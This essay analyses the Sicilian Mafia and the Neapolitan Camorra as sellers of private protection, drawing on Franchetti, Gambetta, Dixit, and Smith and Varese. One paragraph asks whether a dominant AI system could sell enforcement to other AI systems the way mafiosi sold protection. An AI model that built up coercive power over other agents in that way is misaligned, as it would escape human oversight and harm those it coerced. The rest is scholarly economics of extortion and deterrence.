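# The Sicilian Mafia as a private protection industry, and whether a dominant AI system could sell enforcement in the same way

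## What it means to call the Mafia a protection industry

The Sicilian Mafia is a criminal organisation that arose in western Sicily in the nineteenth century and still operates there. Its members call it Cosa Nostra ("our thing") and call themselves men of honour. It consists of local groups called families (*cosche*, singular *cosca*), each claiming one territory, usually a town, village or city district. Schneider (2018) counts initiation rites among the marks of a mafia, and adds that members spend a good deal of time making peace among themselves and raise funds for imprisoned members. The Italian sociologist Diego Gambetta, in his essay *Mafia: The Price of Distrust* (1988; electronic edition 2000), dates the first official report of such an organisation to 1838. The earliest known document to use the word "mafia" is a prefect's report of 1865. The word has never had one agreed meaning,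 and the historian Salvatore Lupo thinks this ambiguity helped make it popular (von Lampe 2011, a review of Lupo's *History of the Mafia*).

Mafiosi have made money from cattle, land, building contracts, drugs and much else. Gambetta, building on a study that Leopoldo Franchetti completed in 1876, argues that all of these involve one underlying business, the sale of protection. Protection here means shielding a client from theft, cheating, competitors or violence, and it depends on the seller's ability to punish. It is easy to understand why people pay for safety from thieves, but less obvious why anyone would pay a criminal to make sure that a business partner keeps his word.

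### Deals without a court

Suppose a load of grain is worth 6 to a farmer and 10 to a miller. At a price of 8, each gains 2. But if the farmer delivers first, the miller can keep the grain and refuse to pay, so he gains 10 instead of 2 and the farmer loses 6. If the miller pays first, the farmer can keep both the grain and the money and gain 8 instead of 2. Each knows the other would gain by cheating, so neither will go first, and they miss a deal worth 4 to them together.

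Kinship, friendship or the prospect of future business often solves the problem. Where these are missing, the parties need a guarantor, a third party who makes a deal credible by promising to punish whoever breaks it. In the example, the miller would prefer to pay if he were certain to face a penalty of more than 8 for not paying. Either a court or an armed man can impose such a penalty.

Sellers can also cheat by passing off bad goods as good ones. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars, where bad ones are called "lemons" in American slang. Suppose half the cars on a market are good, and a good car is worth 100 to a buyer and 90 to its owner, while a lemon is worth 40 to a buyer and 30 to its owner. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average, 70. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers can work this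 out, so they offer at most 40, and only lemons are sold. Gambetta takes from Akerlof the conclusion that a high expected risk of being cheated can prevent a market from forming or cause it to collapse. A guarantor who punishes the sellers of lemons can keep such a market open. Gambetta's main illustration is a Neapolitan strongman who supervised horse sales.

### Franchetti's account of 1876

Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner, spent four months in Sicily in 1876 with two friends, Sidney Sonnino and Enea Cavalieri. The Italian Parliament had already ordered an official inquiry into the island, but the three men expected witnesses to be timid in front of a commission and its stenographers, so they held private conversations instead. Cavalieri described their method in his preface to the second edition of Franchetti and Sonnino's *La Sicilia nel 1876* (1925). They carried some forty letters of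 introduction, said they were there to study farm contracts, took no notes while people talked, and wrote down in the evening what they remembered. People probably spoke more candidly as a result, but no reader can check the conversations against a transcript.

The explanation begins with the courts. In *Condizioni politiche e amministrative della Sicilia* (partial reprint 2017), his own volume of the joint work, Franchetti followed a criminal case through its stages to show where it failed. A statement to the police did not count as testimony. The witness had to repeat it to an investigating magistrate, sign it, and repeat it again in open court. Witnesses usually denied to the magistrate that they had ever spoken, so the case lapsed and the suspect went free and might then kill those who had named him. On 1 January 1875, 1,368 people in Sicily were evading arrest warrants, 573 of them in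 the province of Palermo. Some officials were complicit in crime. One local magistrate had bought half the grain from a theft in his own district. Most important for trade, people did not dare to invoke the law against the powerful in private disputes over money and property.

Distrusted courts alone would not produce an organisation that sells violence, and Franchetti also considers the men who used it. Under feudalism, force was the privilege of the barons in law and in practice. Their armed retainers, the *bravi*, sometimes extorted money for themselves but mostly served their masters. In 1812 the Sicilian Parliament, with British troops on the island, voted for a constitution on the English model and for the abolition of feudalism. The law then gradually stopped recognising private violence of any kind, a change Franchetti regarded as complete only with the Italian legislation of 1860.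 The state still could not suppress private violence, so what had been the privilege of one class became open to anybody able to use it. The *industria della violenza*, the industry of violence, now had an existence and organisation of its own. Violent men still took commissions, but they also worked on their own account, and people with small interests, who could never have kept a retainer, could now obtain the services of one.

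Gambetta gave a more plainly economic version of the same story in an interview with Five Books. He said that private property spread quickly after 1812 as the estates of the barons and the Church were broken up, and that the barons' former guards, who had lost their jobs, found a market for their skills in settling the resulting disputes. Franchetti, in the full text of his joint work with Sonnino, wrote instead that land changed hands after 1812 but was not divided much, and that the class of owners grew only a little. The difference matters because Gambetta's version depends on there being many new owners with something to protect. Economists have since put rival accounts of the Mafia's origins to statistical tests.

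Franchetti meant the comparison with an industry literally. He found that the middle class ran most of the business around Palermo, though elsewhere in Europe it supported public order. His explanation was that people with something to lose obey the law when it protects what they have. Where using violence is no riskier than abstaining from it, they lack that reason to obey, and they bring to violence the foresight and caution that would have made them good merchants. The *capo mafia*, or local boss, acted as capitalist, entrepreneur and manager. He divided the work, disciplined those who carried it out, and judged from the state of the market whether a stubborn person should receive a warning shot, lose his animals or die.

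This class also had interests distinct from those of its customers. Its members often fought one another, but they all needed to practise their trade safely. Franchetti traced the code of *omertà* to that shared need. The code forbade anyone, on pain of death and dishonour, to turn to the law against violence. He rejected the usual explanation, an inherited hatred of government, because mafiosi had more than once worked with the police and made up much of the mounted constabulary. That rules out a principled refusal by mafiosi to deal with the state, but it hardly rules out that ordinary Sicilians distrusted the state for reasons unrelated to the mafiosi.

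### Gambetta's thesis and its evidence

Gambetta reads Franchetti as describing two kinds of distrust. Sicilians could not trust the law to punish broken agreements predictably, so they could not trust each other in business outside small circles. Gambetta adds that people also needed some chance of getting ahead, a condition Franchetti left implicit. In villages where everyone was poor and would remain so, distrust produced isolation and misery but gave no one much reason to specialise in overpowering his neighbours. Organised crime grew where land, markets or thriving agriculture offered something to gain.

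Gambetta's book *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) argues that the Mafia is a specific economic enterprise, an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. The book compares it with ordinary trades such as car-making, insurance and advertising. It also says that smaller groups in Sicily sell protection, and that the Mafia grudgingly shares the market with them.

Calling the Mafia a protection industry separates its trade from the trade in illegal goods. A heroin dealer buys a product and sells it at a higher price. He cannot sue a supplier who cheats him or call the police when someone robs him, so he has good reason to want protection. The man who sells him that protection need not handle the heroin. Many mafiosi have done both, but on Gambetta's account, selling protection is what makes someone a mafioso. Gambetta had already complained in the earlier essay that scholars mistook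 a change in the field in which mafiosi operated for a change in what they did there.

The essay and the book emphasize different activities. In the essay, the Mafia's most important activity is enforcing monopolies over as many resources as possible in a territory, such as land, water, auctions, ports and public works. In the book, it is selling protection. The two descriptions are compatible, because clients pay for keeping competitors away, among other things. But this is a different service from ensuring an honest sale, since a buyer who wants an honest sale gains nothing from the exclusion of other sellers and will usually pay more because of it. Saying that the Mafia "sells" protection also leaves open whether clients had a choice, and Gambetta concedes that it is often very hard to distinguish protection against real threats from protection against threats that the protector creates.

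Much of the evidence for Gambetta's book comes from the work of Judge Giovanni Falcone and his colleagues in Palermo and Agrigento in the 1980s. They obtained confessions from eight mafiosi, which led to a series of trials. The best-known witness was Tommaso Buscetta. According to Gambetta's essay, Buscetta decided to talk in 1983, after half of his relatives were murdered, and his confession brought nearly 500 people to trial in Palermo. Such testimony from former members was a great advance on what earlier writers had. When Franchetti asked whether the criminals around Palermo had statutes and penalties for traitors, everyone he spoke to claimed not to know.

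Eight witnesses are still few, however, and they were not a random sample. A witness may accuse former associates because they killed his relatives, or because he wants to please the prosecutors he is cooperating with. All eight also knew the business as sellers. They could report what they did for clients and what they took in return, but they were poorly placed to say whether the clients thought the price fair or would have paid it if they had not been afraid. Their memories go back only some decades, so the claim that the same industry has existed for well over a century rests on the resemblance between what they described and what Franchetti saw. Gambetta was aware of the general difficulty, and his article *Fragments of an economic theory of the mafia* (1988) opens with the complaint that facts and anecdotes about the Mafia were abundant, but scholars had no theory for separating reliable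 evidence from distorted evidence. A theory can help with that, but there is an obvious danger that scholars will use it to justify accepting the anecdotes that fit it.

Scalia (2016), in *Crime, Networks and Power*, objects that the phrase "an industry of private protection" neglects the political, social and cultural sides of the Mafia. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it applies less well to the essay, where Gambetta gives politicians' need for votes as one reason the Mafia survived.

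### A common misreading

In a passage quoted in the political scientist Henry Farrell's *Napoleons of crime* (2007), Gambetta argues that the foundations of the protection industry were probably already in place when Italy unified in 1860–61. The new state had to establish itself where no credible authority had existed before, and against a rival that had already shaped how people did business. Gambetta adds that this state was no weaker and no more repressive than other liberal states of its time. His thesis is easily misread as a claim that the Mafia stepped in because the state failed to protect its citizens. The legal scholar Ilya Somin came close to this reading in 2007, when he credited Gambetta with showing that the Mafia flourished because it protected people, property and contracts better than the authorities did. Farrell replied that Gambetta argues nothing of the kind.

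Farrell also restates Gambetta's question of why violent men in parts of Sicily, and at first only there, became independent and sold their services to others. Many places in southern Europe had weak government and violent men, but in most of them these men took orders from the local elite. The lack of a trusted authority is part of the answer because it explains the demand for protection, but it does not show that the supplier served the public.

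Franchetti's own observations are strong evidence against the benign reading. He reported that anyone with money, cunning or connections could find a patron, while most peasants had nothing to offer in return and remained exposed to everyone's abuses. In another country, their only defence would have been the law. Gambetta describes the outcome for the region as a collective disaster, with very high murder rates, more cheating, worse goods and the emigration of many of its ablest people. But he insists that each client may have acted sensibly in buying protection, given that the others were buying it too.

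AI systems that make deals with one another could face the same problem as the farmer and the miller, because courts may be unable or unwilling to enforce those deals. That raises the question of whether a dominant AI system, one able to impose losses that the others can neither match nor prevent, could sell them enforcement as the mafiosi did.

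## How a mafioso guarantees a sale between people who distrust each other

The fullest example of a guaranteed sale in Gambetta's essay comes from Naples, where the guarantor was a camorrista, a member of the Camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the Mafia. Monnier, a writer who lived in Naples, recorded the story in *La camorra* (1863), while the new Italian government was arresting camorristi. He asked a coachman about the Camorra, and the man replied that he was ruined. He had bought a horse that went only where it liked, slipped on slopes and took fright at bells and firecrackers, and the day before it had trampled a flock of sheep. He said that a camorrista who protected him would have spared him this. That man supervised sales at the horse market and took a tip from both buyer and seller. A year earlier, he had passed off the coachman's blind horse as a good one. The coachman called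 him "a great gentleman", but he was now in prison, and the coachman had been forced to buy without him.

The camorrista had therefore kept a client from buying bad horses at the market, but had also helped the same client sell a bad horse to someone else.

This is one conversation, and Monnier may well have polished it. The philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote that his uncle Silvio Spaventa, then a government official in Naples, had Monnier write the book. Monnier had little reason to invent praise for a camorrista in a book with official backing. But he wanted to show how deeply the Camorra had corrupted the city, and a victim who misses his oppressor suits that purpose. *Littérature et politique aux origines de la camorra* points out that older historians were much more sceptical that the Camorra was an organised sect. That doubt matters less here, because the coachman's story requires only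 one feared man at a horse market.

In Gambetta's English version of the story, the camorrista "used to control the horse market", but in the Italian edition of 1863 he only has his place there and watches over the sales. It is unclear from the Italian wording whether he could shut a dealer out of the market.

### What the penalty has to achieve

An invented example shows how much a guarantor must be able to do. A sound horse is worth 100 to a buyer and 60 to its seller, while a lame horse is worth 10 to either of them. The seller owns one of each, the price is 80, and the buyer cannot tell them apart at the time of sale. The seller earns 20 if he hands over the sound horse and 70 if he hands over the lame one. The buyer can work this out, and since he would lose 70 on a lame horse, he does not buy, so the two miss a trade that would have gained them 40 between them.

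Cheating earns the seller 50 more than honesty does, so he will deal honestly only if he expects cheating to cost him at least 50. Write *q* for the chance that the guarantor detects the fraud and punishes it, and *F* for the loss he then imposes. The condition is

*q* × *F* ≥ 50.

If the guarantor always finds out, a penalty of 50 is enough. If he finds out half the time, the penalty must be 100, more than the price of the horse. If he finds out one time in five, it must be 250.

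With these figures, making the seller refund the buyer may not be enough to deter cheating. A seller who has to return the 80 and take back a horse worth 10 loses 70, which deters him if he is certain to be caught. If he is caught half the time, he expects to lose only 35, and cheating still pays. The guarantor must then take a further 30 from him each time he is caught, or hurt him in a way he dislikes as much as losing 30. Many small dealers could not have paid a fine of several times the price of a horse, so a guarantor who could threaten only fines would have had little hold over them. This is one reason violence is useful to a guarantor. Mises Daily's *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?*, a critical review of Gambetta's 1993 book, quotes Gambetta as saying that the ability to inflict punishment is "crucial to the role of guarantor".

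### From the request to the punishment

The sale begins when one of the parties asks for a guarantor. A party who already has a protector, like the coachman whose protector was standing at the market, may only need to let the other side know whose client he is. The review in Mises Daily gives an imaginary example, a warning not to cheat Carlo because he has Peppe's protection.

The parties then need terms that the guarantor can check afterwards. In the invented sale, the horse must be sound on the day it changes hands, and the buyer must pay 80. If he pays later, the guarantor has to watch him too, because the buyer would gain 80 by keeping both the horse and the money. A market gardener from the fertile land outside Naples described such a case to Monnier. Growers like him entrusted their produce to street hawkers, who sold it around the city and owed the growers the takings. The Camorra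 charged the growers a soldo, a small coin, for each basket at the city gate. In return, a camorrista watched the hawkers, collected what they owed and passed it on to the growers in full.

The Camorra's usual fee in Naples was a tenth, which it took from cab fares and card winnings, among other things. The coachman does not say what he tipped at the horse market. If the buyer and seller in the example each paid a tenth of the price, the guarantor would receive 16 and each party would keep 12 of the 20 he gained from the trade. If the two fees came to more than 40, the whole gain from the trade, at least one party would do better not to trade, unless he feared what the guarantor would do to him for refusing. Gambetta also mentions fees in the form of presents in kind, favours and credit for future transactions. Mafiosi did not keep to a fixed tariff. The price of protection depends on the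 customer's wealth and position, the service he wants and the seller's whims, according to a passage from the 1993 book quoted in Mises Daily.

The exchange may look like any other, except that the guarantor is present or everyone knows of his interest in it. If the seller brings the sound horse he promised, nothing further happens. The threat of a penalty deters cheating without anyone having to carry it out, so a guarantor with credible threats can supervise many sales with little violence.

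If the horse turns out to be lame, the buyer complains to the guarantor, who has to decide whether the complaint is true. Horses can go lame after a sale, and a buyer who regrets his purchase may blame the seller for an injury he caused himself. A guarantor who punished the seller after every complaint would encourage false complaints, and honest sellers would stop paying him. He therefore has to inspect the horse, question people and know the trade. The parties cannot rely on settled law to predict his verdict. Gambetta writes in the 1993 book that mafiosi often breach and manipulate the norms they profess, and that these norms are not a fixed code that everyone agrees on.

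Finally, the guarantor enforces the judgment. He may order a refund, take a fine or have the cheat beaten. The coachman does not say what his protector would have done, but Gambetta presumes that his means included a reputation for toughness. Even when a strong person recovers money, the victim may not get it. Monnier tells of a servant at his hotel who carried a knife and dominated the other servants, though she was not a camorrista. When camorristi at the port took five soldi from one of the hotel's porters, she went there and shouted until a crowd gathered and the police came running. The camorristi gave her the coins, but Monnier never learned whether she passed them on to the porter.

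### Settling ordinary disputes

People also brought disputes to strongmen when nobody had arranged a guarantee beforehand. Monnier quotes a deputy named Lazzaro, who said the camorrista acted as justice of the peace in his quarter. According to Lazzaro, people could not appeal against the camorrista's decisions and never disobeyed them, and the decisions were often very fair and spared people expensive lawsuits. Monnier wrote that he had checked this account and found it perfectly accurate, although he also defined the Camorra as organised extortion.

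The Sicilian evidence describes a similar role in more general terms. A passage in *The Last Struggle With The Mafia*, by Cesare Mori, the prefect who led the Fascist government's campaign against the Mafia, claims that its orders "had the force of laws". According to the passage, the Mafia's leaders imposed penalties and its officers carried them out, and its local associations ordinarily exercised jurisdiction in the smaller towns. Owners and businessmen paid for its protection to insure themselves and their goods. The passage also says that a traveller in parts of Sicily was safer with two Mafia associates than with two or more policemen. Mori had reason to make the Mafia look formidable, and the passage names no particular dispute.

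Drawing on fieldwork they began in the mid-1960s in a town in the western interior of Sicily, the anthropologists Schneider and Schneider describe in *Omertà* people who regarded justice as a private matter, and mafiosi who presented themselves to businesses and landowners as "problem-solvers". Some people saw Calogero Vizzini, the boss of the small town of Villalba until his death in 1954, as an intermediary who stood for order and peace. He had used violence to establish his position early in his career and needed less of it later. But a mafioso who presents himself as a peacemaker is also advertising, and the description does not show how often he decided fairly.

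Gambetta's essay gives less Sicilian evidence of guaranteed sales than his argument needs. It describes no Sicilian horse or cattle sale comparable to the coachman's. Gambetta says that several later sources confirm the substance of the coachman's account, but one of the two he cites is a chapter in a history of Calabria, on the mainland. Bandiera, in a paper on the Mafia's origins, reads both Franchetti and Gambetta as arguing that the Mafia at first sold landowners protection from predatory attacks, which is a different service from vouching for the quality of a horse. A man strong enough to punish thieves could also punish cheats, so Sicilian mafiosi plausibly did both. The Neapolitan evidence makes this more plausible but cannot show how common it was in Sicily.

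People also have different reasons to pay for a guarantee than for a settlement. In a guaranteed sale, the parties accept the guarantor before they trade, and without him they might not trade at all. In a dispute, one party may bring in a strongman whom the other never chose. If people expect him to settle any quarrel in his district, they can rely on that when they trade instead of paying for a guarantee in advance, which someone who sells guarantees will want to prevent.

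### Why both buyer and seller pay

When the coachman bought a horse, he tipped the camorrista to avoid getting a bad one. The seller's tip is harder to explain. Gambetta offers two explanations, which can both be true of the same payment.

The seller pays because the guarantee helps him too. In the invented example, the honest seller earns 20 with a guarantor and nothing without one, because the buyer would otherwise stay away, so he should be willing to give up part of the 20. If there were only one buyer, one seller and one mafioso in the world, all three would gain. The arrangement would still cost more than if the buyer and seller were simply honest with each other, but it would be better than no sale.

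The second explanation applies when several sellers compete. Suppose three dealers all have sound horses at 80, and the buyer trusts none of them. The guarantor can vouch for any of them, so he can decide which one makes the sale. Each dealer would pay to be chosen. The tip then buys both the buyer's trust and the exclusion of the other dealers, and that exclusion may raise the price the buyer pays.

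That extra cost depends on how many dealers the guarantor serves. If he vouched for all three, the buyer could bargain with each and the price could fall from 80 towards 60. The winning dealer would then earn almost nothing from which to pay the guarantor, but the buyer would gain nearly 40 and could pay him a larger fee instead. In principle, a guarantor could therefore earn just as much by serving every dealer and charging the buyers. The example explains why dealers want him to exclude their rivals, but not why he would agree.

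### Why the guarantor serves only some sellers

Gambetta says the available evidence suggests that mafiosi tend to guarantee a limited number of sellers at the expense of the rest. He also considers the possibility that a mafioso might guarantee every seller in the market and leave customers to choose by taste, price and visible quality. Trust would then be a public good, which everyone could benefit from whether or not they had paid for it.

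A mafioso has trouble collecting fees for a guarantee that covers every dealer in a market. If buyers believe that all the dealers are honest because he watches over the market, each dealer can benefit from that trust while claiming that he never asked for the service. The mafioso can more easily charge for a guarantee that covers a named dealer, because he can withdraw it if that dealer does not pay.

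A mafioso who vouches for fifty dealers also has a harder time checking for fraud than one who vouches for five, so he will miss more of it. In the example, the penalty must double if he detects only half the frauds. Every lame horse sold under his guarantee damages the reputation from which he earns his living.

Gambetta's remaining reason is that the mafioso wants the buyer to know that a particular sale went well because of him. A buyer who comes home with a sound horse might otherwise conclude that the dealer is honest. Next year he would go straight to the same dealer, and neither of them would need the mafioso. A general guarantee over the whole market would make the mafioso's role in each sale less clear, and buyers might come to think that dealers were simply honest.

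Monnier's book allows a rough check on the first two reasons, because some camorristi in it did protect everyone present. In the gambling dens of Naples, a camorrista stood over the players and took a tenth of the winnings. Players often wanted him there, since he prevented cheating, ruled on doubtful games, punished cheats himself and stepped in when knives were drawn. The Camorra also watched the hawkers on behalf of any grower who had paid at the city gate. The guarantor at the card table could see the play and take his share before anyone left, and the Camorra could collect at the gate from every grower who came into the city. This fits Gambetta's argument that guarantors become selective when fees are hard to collect and dealings are hard to watch. It also means that selective protection is not essential to the trade. The coachman's camorrista may have protected more of the horse market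 than Gambetta assumes, since he watched over the sales and took tips from both sides.

Gambetta says that when a mafioso guarantees only some dealers, trust becomes a positional good, one that a person can enjoy only if others do not. Ordinarily, two dealers can both be known as honest, and each honest sale may make people more willing to trade with strangers. In the market Gambetta describes, a dealer gains trust because the mafioso guarantees his sales but not those of the dealer at the next stall, who loses trust as a result.

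An unprotected dealer gains little by offering better horses or lower prices, because buyers do not believe him. He does better to find a mafioso of his own, or to become one. Gambetta quotes a Sicilian proverb that your enemy is the man in your own trade. As more dealers find protectors, their commercial rivalries can turn into rivalries between men who use violence, and the dealers spend on protection what they might have spent on better horses.

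Trust is a positional good here only because the guarantor limits who gets it. If he could watch every sale and collect payment from everyone, he might guarantee the entire market, as the camorristi did at the card tables. His only remaining reason to prevent buyers and sellers from trusting each other directly would be his wish to keep the credit for honest sales.

### Whether guarantors spread distrust on purpose

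The coachman sold the blind horse to another buyer with the camorrista's help. Gambetta first considers a simple explanation. The victim may have been an occasional buyer who was not worth protecting for one sale, while the coachman was a client whose interests, including dishonest ones, were worth promoting. Gambetta then offers "a more subtle interpretation". By arranging for an unprotected buyer to get a blind horse, the camorrista may have been reminding everyone what happens to people who do without him. Gambetta writes that a mafioso has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust into the market", because distrust raises the demand for protection.

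The guarantor would lose his fees if buyers and sellers came to trust each other on their own, so he has an interest in their distrust. That doesn't show that he acts to maintain it, and the coachman's story supports only part of the claim. It is evidence that a camorrista once knowingly helped a client cheat somebody. The coachman explained this by saying that the camorrista protected him, and said nothing about a warning to other buyers. He was hardly in a position to know his protector's wider plans. Gambetta's view that the cheating was meant as a warning is therefore conjecture.

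The simple explanation is sufficient, because a guarantor has a good reason to cheat outsiders for his clients even if he never thinks about the general level of trust. In the invented example, a client earns 70 by selling a lame horse as sound and 20 from an honest sale, so he could pay the guarantor up to 50 more for helping with the fraud.

A demonstration might not have worked, either. Other buyers would have had to hear about the fraud and draw the right conclusion from it. They might have decided to get a protector if they learned that the victim had none, but if they heard that the camorrista had personally vouched for a blind horse, they might have decided that his word was worthless. A guarantor's temptation to cheat is a problem for his business in any case. The coachman doesn't explain how the camorrista made the horse pass for a good one.

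Stronger evidence for the conjecture would be a fraud that brought no client any profit, a series of frauds against people who had recently refused protection, or testimony from a former mafioso that he had ordered bad sales to frighten others into paying. The essay offers none of this and presents the idea as an interpretation. Others have since repeated it less cautiously. Crooked Timber (2004), an academic blog, reports that Gambetta "points out" that mafiosi may sometimes have an interest in brokering bad deals to keep people from coming to trust each other independently.

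It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a guarantor can live off distrust without creating it, as long as he does nothing to help people manage without him. This could leave people dependent on him, as Monnier's market gardener seems to have been. When Monnier told him that he ought to be pleased that the government was suppressing the Camorra, he answered that it would ruin him and the other growers. The hawkers no longer handed over the takings, he said, and the growers now had thirty thieves instead of one. The growers had evidently not found another way to make the hawkers pay while the camorrista did it for them. His protection may have stopped them from looking for one, or the hawkers may have been just as hard to control before he came. The gardener's complaint fits either explanation.

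## Why clients believe the guarantor, and what keeps him honest

Monnier's market gardener paid the Camorra at the city gate, before any hawker had sold his produce. Clients often pay for protection before the trouble they fear occurs, and they can't take the guarantor to court if he fails them. They have to trust that he can punish a cheat, and that he will do so even if the cheat offers him a bribe.

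The main example in the economist Avinash Dixit's *On Modes of Economic Governance* (2001) is a Sicilian counterpart to the Neapolitan horse sale, taken from Gambetta's 1993 book. A cattle-breeder told Gambetta that when a butcher came to buy an animal, each knew the other wanted to cheat him, the breeder over quality and the butcher over payment. They needed a man called Peppe to make them agree, and both paid him a percentage. Peppe took 2 per cent when he mainly supplied information, and more when he also guaranteed quality and payment. This is the kind of Sicilian evidence that Gambetta's essay lacked, although it is again one man's account.

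### Information, force and silence

In Dixit's model, traders hardly ever meet the same partner twice, so a cheat has little to fear from his victim. An intermediary who deals with all the traders can remember who cheated and warn the next partner. Clients who lose money tell him, so he does not have to investigate. He ignores frauds against people who have not paid him, since otherwise they would benefit for free.

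An intermediary who can also punish cheats earns more than one who only sells information about them, for two reasons. First, the information seller's client can cheat once, accept a bad name and go on trading with people who cheat him in return. The information seller must therefore keep his fee low enough that a good name is worth more to the client than one fraud. The enforcer's clients are afraid to cheat, so he can charge them more. Second, people who refuse to pay the enforcer are worse off, because they would have to deal honestly with his clients, who could cheat them freely. Most would rather not trade at all. Dixit offers this as a possible explanation of Peppe's higher commission.

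The ability to punish is hard to acquire but easier to keep. Many mafiosi began their careers with violent acts and later lived on the reputation these gave them, according to Gambetta, who quotes Franchetti's phrase *basta la fama*, "fame is enough". But people also need a reason to believe that the guarantor will carry out his threat. Once a dealer has sold a lame horse as sound, beating him takes effort and carries some risk of arrest or revenge. A guarantor who was about to retire would do better to let the matter drop, and a dealer who knew this would cheat. A guarantor who means to stay in business has a reason to punish, because other clients and dealers are watching. Suppose a punishment costs him 30 and preserves fees of 10 a year that he would otherwise lose. Ignoring that later income is worth less to him, he recovers the cost in three years. Gambetta compares this to a 1982 paper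 in which the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a monopolist can rationally fight a newcomer at a loss if the fight discourages later ones.

A mafioso runs less risk when he punishes someone if witnesses keep silent, and people are less likely to talk if they expect him to punish them. Franchetti found it impossible to tell whether Sicilians kept silent out of faith in the code or out of fear. According to Gambetta, mafiosi can also use less violence by working with relatives and friends, or by giving people a share in their business. Mafiosi tended to understate their power. In 1887 a writer named Alongi remarked that their speech was curt and restrained, in a country where ordinary talk was flowery.

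However, secrecy makes it hard for clients to judge a guarantor. They cannot look up whom he has protected or how often he kept his word, and they may not even be sure he is a mafioso.

### Impostors

Anyone who can pass for a mafioso can collect money from people who fear violence that other men committed. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) models this problem in the extortion of businesses with fixed premises, where the owner fears the man he pays. A guarantor's clients have a similar difficulty, because they discover that he is an impostor only when someone cheats them and goes unpunished.

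In the model, a man demands money from a business owner, who does not know whether he is a real mafioso or a "faker" using the Mafia's name. The owner pays or refuses, and the man then decides whether to punish a refusal. Police presence is high or low by chance. In the version with a single demand, real mafiosi punish only when police presence is low, and fakers never punish, because they fear both the police and the Mafia. *The Extortion Relationship* (2016), a simulation study that takes the model as its starting point, states the owner's rule. He pays if

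*p* × *D* ≥ *E*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *D* the damage it would do and *E* the sum demanded.

Suppose a man demands 100 from an owner, who would suffer 2,000 in damage if punished for refusing. The owner pays if he thinks the chance of punishment is at least 5 per cent. That chance is the probability that the man is a real mafioso multiplied by the probability that police presence is low. The model has three kinds of outcome, depending mainly on the police.

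If police presence is low only 2 per cent of the time, the owner refuses even a man he knows to be a mafioso. Fakers have nothing to gain, so they stay away. Mafiosi still make demands, and they punish refusals when police presence is low.

If police presence is low half the time and nine in ten of the men who make demands are genuine, an owner who refuses to pay has a 45 per cent chance of being punished. At that risk, every owner pays everyone who asks, so owners never learn which men were genuine. Fakers collect too, and only the danger of being caught on the Mafia's territory deters them.

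In the intermediate case, where police presence is low, say, a fifth of the time, an owner should pay a known mafioso. But if only one in five of the men who ask is genuine, he should refuse, because the chance of punishment is then 4 per cent. Owners would stop paying if every faker made demands, but if none did, owners would pay readily and faking would be profitable. In equilibrium, fakers make demands some of the time and owners pay some of the time. Some owners refuse a real mafioso by mistake and are punished.

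Violence therefore occurs only where owners refuse, and in places with few police it stops once the Mafia has got rid of the fakers and established control. It returns when conditions change, such as the strength of the police or the size of the demands. A district may have few beatings because the Mafia is absent or because everybody pays, and we cannot tell which from crime figures alone.

Smith and Varese also consider what happens when the same two people meet twice. An owner who refuses the first demand risks punishment, but he may discover that the man is a faker and save two payments. A man who punishes the first refusal may collect the second payment. Both sides therefore have more reason to be tough at the first meeting, and under some conditions even fakers punish.

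The simulation in *The Extortion Relationship* adds memory. An owner who has just been punished is certain that refusing again would bring another punishment. His estimate of that chance then falls by about 9 per cent with each step, and he pays 100 every thirty steps. With the damage set at 1,000,000, he keeps paying for 96 steps, so one punishment yields about three payments, or 300. When the cost of punishing someone, which mainly stands for the risk of arrest, was 300, the simulated mafiosi punished regularly. When it was 1,000, they could not keep this up, and in the runs without fakers every owner ended up refusing. In a second version, owners also took account of what happened to their neighbours, and the Mafia needed far less violence to keep them paying. The numbers are arbitrary, but the reason for this difference does not depend on them. When a whole street hears about a fire,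 the Mafia can recover the cost of setting it from every frightened shopkeeper instead of only the victim.

### Why he does not sell out his client

A real mafioso can profit more than an impostor by betraying a client, because people believe him. In the invented horse sale, a dealer gains 50 by selling a lame horse as sound. The dealer could offer the guarantor almost all of that to stay quiet, and the buyer might never know. Dixit, who later wrote *Lawlessness and Economics* (2004), asks when an intermediary who cares only about profit will refuse.

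He will refuse if he has more to lose. Let *G* be what he gains at once by cheating his client, and *R* the fee income per period that he would lose if clients found out. Let *q* be the chance that they do. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one period from now is worth today. If δ is 0.9, a fee of 10 next year is worth 9 now, and a fee of 10 the year after is worth 8.1. All the future fees together are worth

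*R*δ + *R*δ² + *R*δ³ + … = *R*δ/(1 − δ).

If he cheats, he loses this sum with probability *q*. He therefore stays honest if

*G* ≤ *q* × *R* × δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose *R* is 10 and clients are certain to discover a betrayal. If δ is 0.9, the limit is 90, so the guarantor turns down a bribe of 50. If δ is 0.5, the limit is 10 and he takes the bribe. He also takes it if δ is 0.9 but clients discover only half of all betrayals, because the limit is then 45.

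In Dixit's model, the discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that the guarantor and the client will still be there to exchange future fees. A guarantor who values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's and has a 95 per cent chance of still being in business has an effective discount factor of about 0.9. With fees of 10, his limit is about 93. If his chance of still being in business falls to 50 per cent, the limit falls to about 9. A mafioso who expects to be dead or in prison soon is therefore a poor guarantor, even if he has been reliable until now.

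The fee income at risk depends on who hears of the betrayal. If the cheated buyer tells nobody, the guarantor may lose one client. If twenty clients who each pay 10 hear of it and leave, he loses 200 a period, and the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 rises from 90 to 1,800. The silence that protects him from the police probably also makes it harder for his clients to share what they know about him, which lowers both *q* and *R*.

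Dixit's own conditions have the same structure. One concerns an information seller who threatens to report an honest client as a cheat unless the client pays again. He can demand at most one more fee, because the client would walk away rather than pay more. His gain is therefore one period's fee, and if the service costs little to provide, he resists the temptation when the effective discount factor is above one half. An armed man can take more than a fee. If he could rob a client of 200 and would lose only 10 a year by doing so, he would hold back only if his discount factor were above 0.95.

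The condition for refusing a bribe is more complicated, because a client who loses money cannot be sure why. His guarantor may have betrayed him, or the client may have met one of the few people in the model whom no threat deters. If the client always forgave the guarantor, the guarantor could betray him without penalty. In Dixit's solution, the client breaks off relations with a certain probability after each loss, and this probability takes the place of *q*. Some honest guarantors therefore lose clients through bad luck. The printed formula does not include this probability as a direct factor, but Dixit remarks that the required fee grows without limit as the probability falls to zero, which makes sense only if the factor belongs there.

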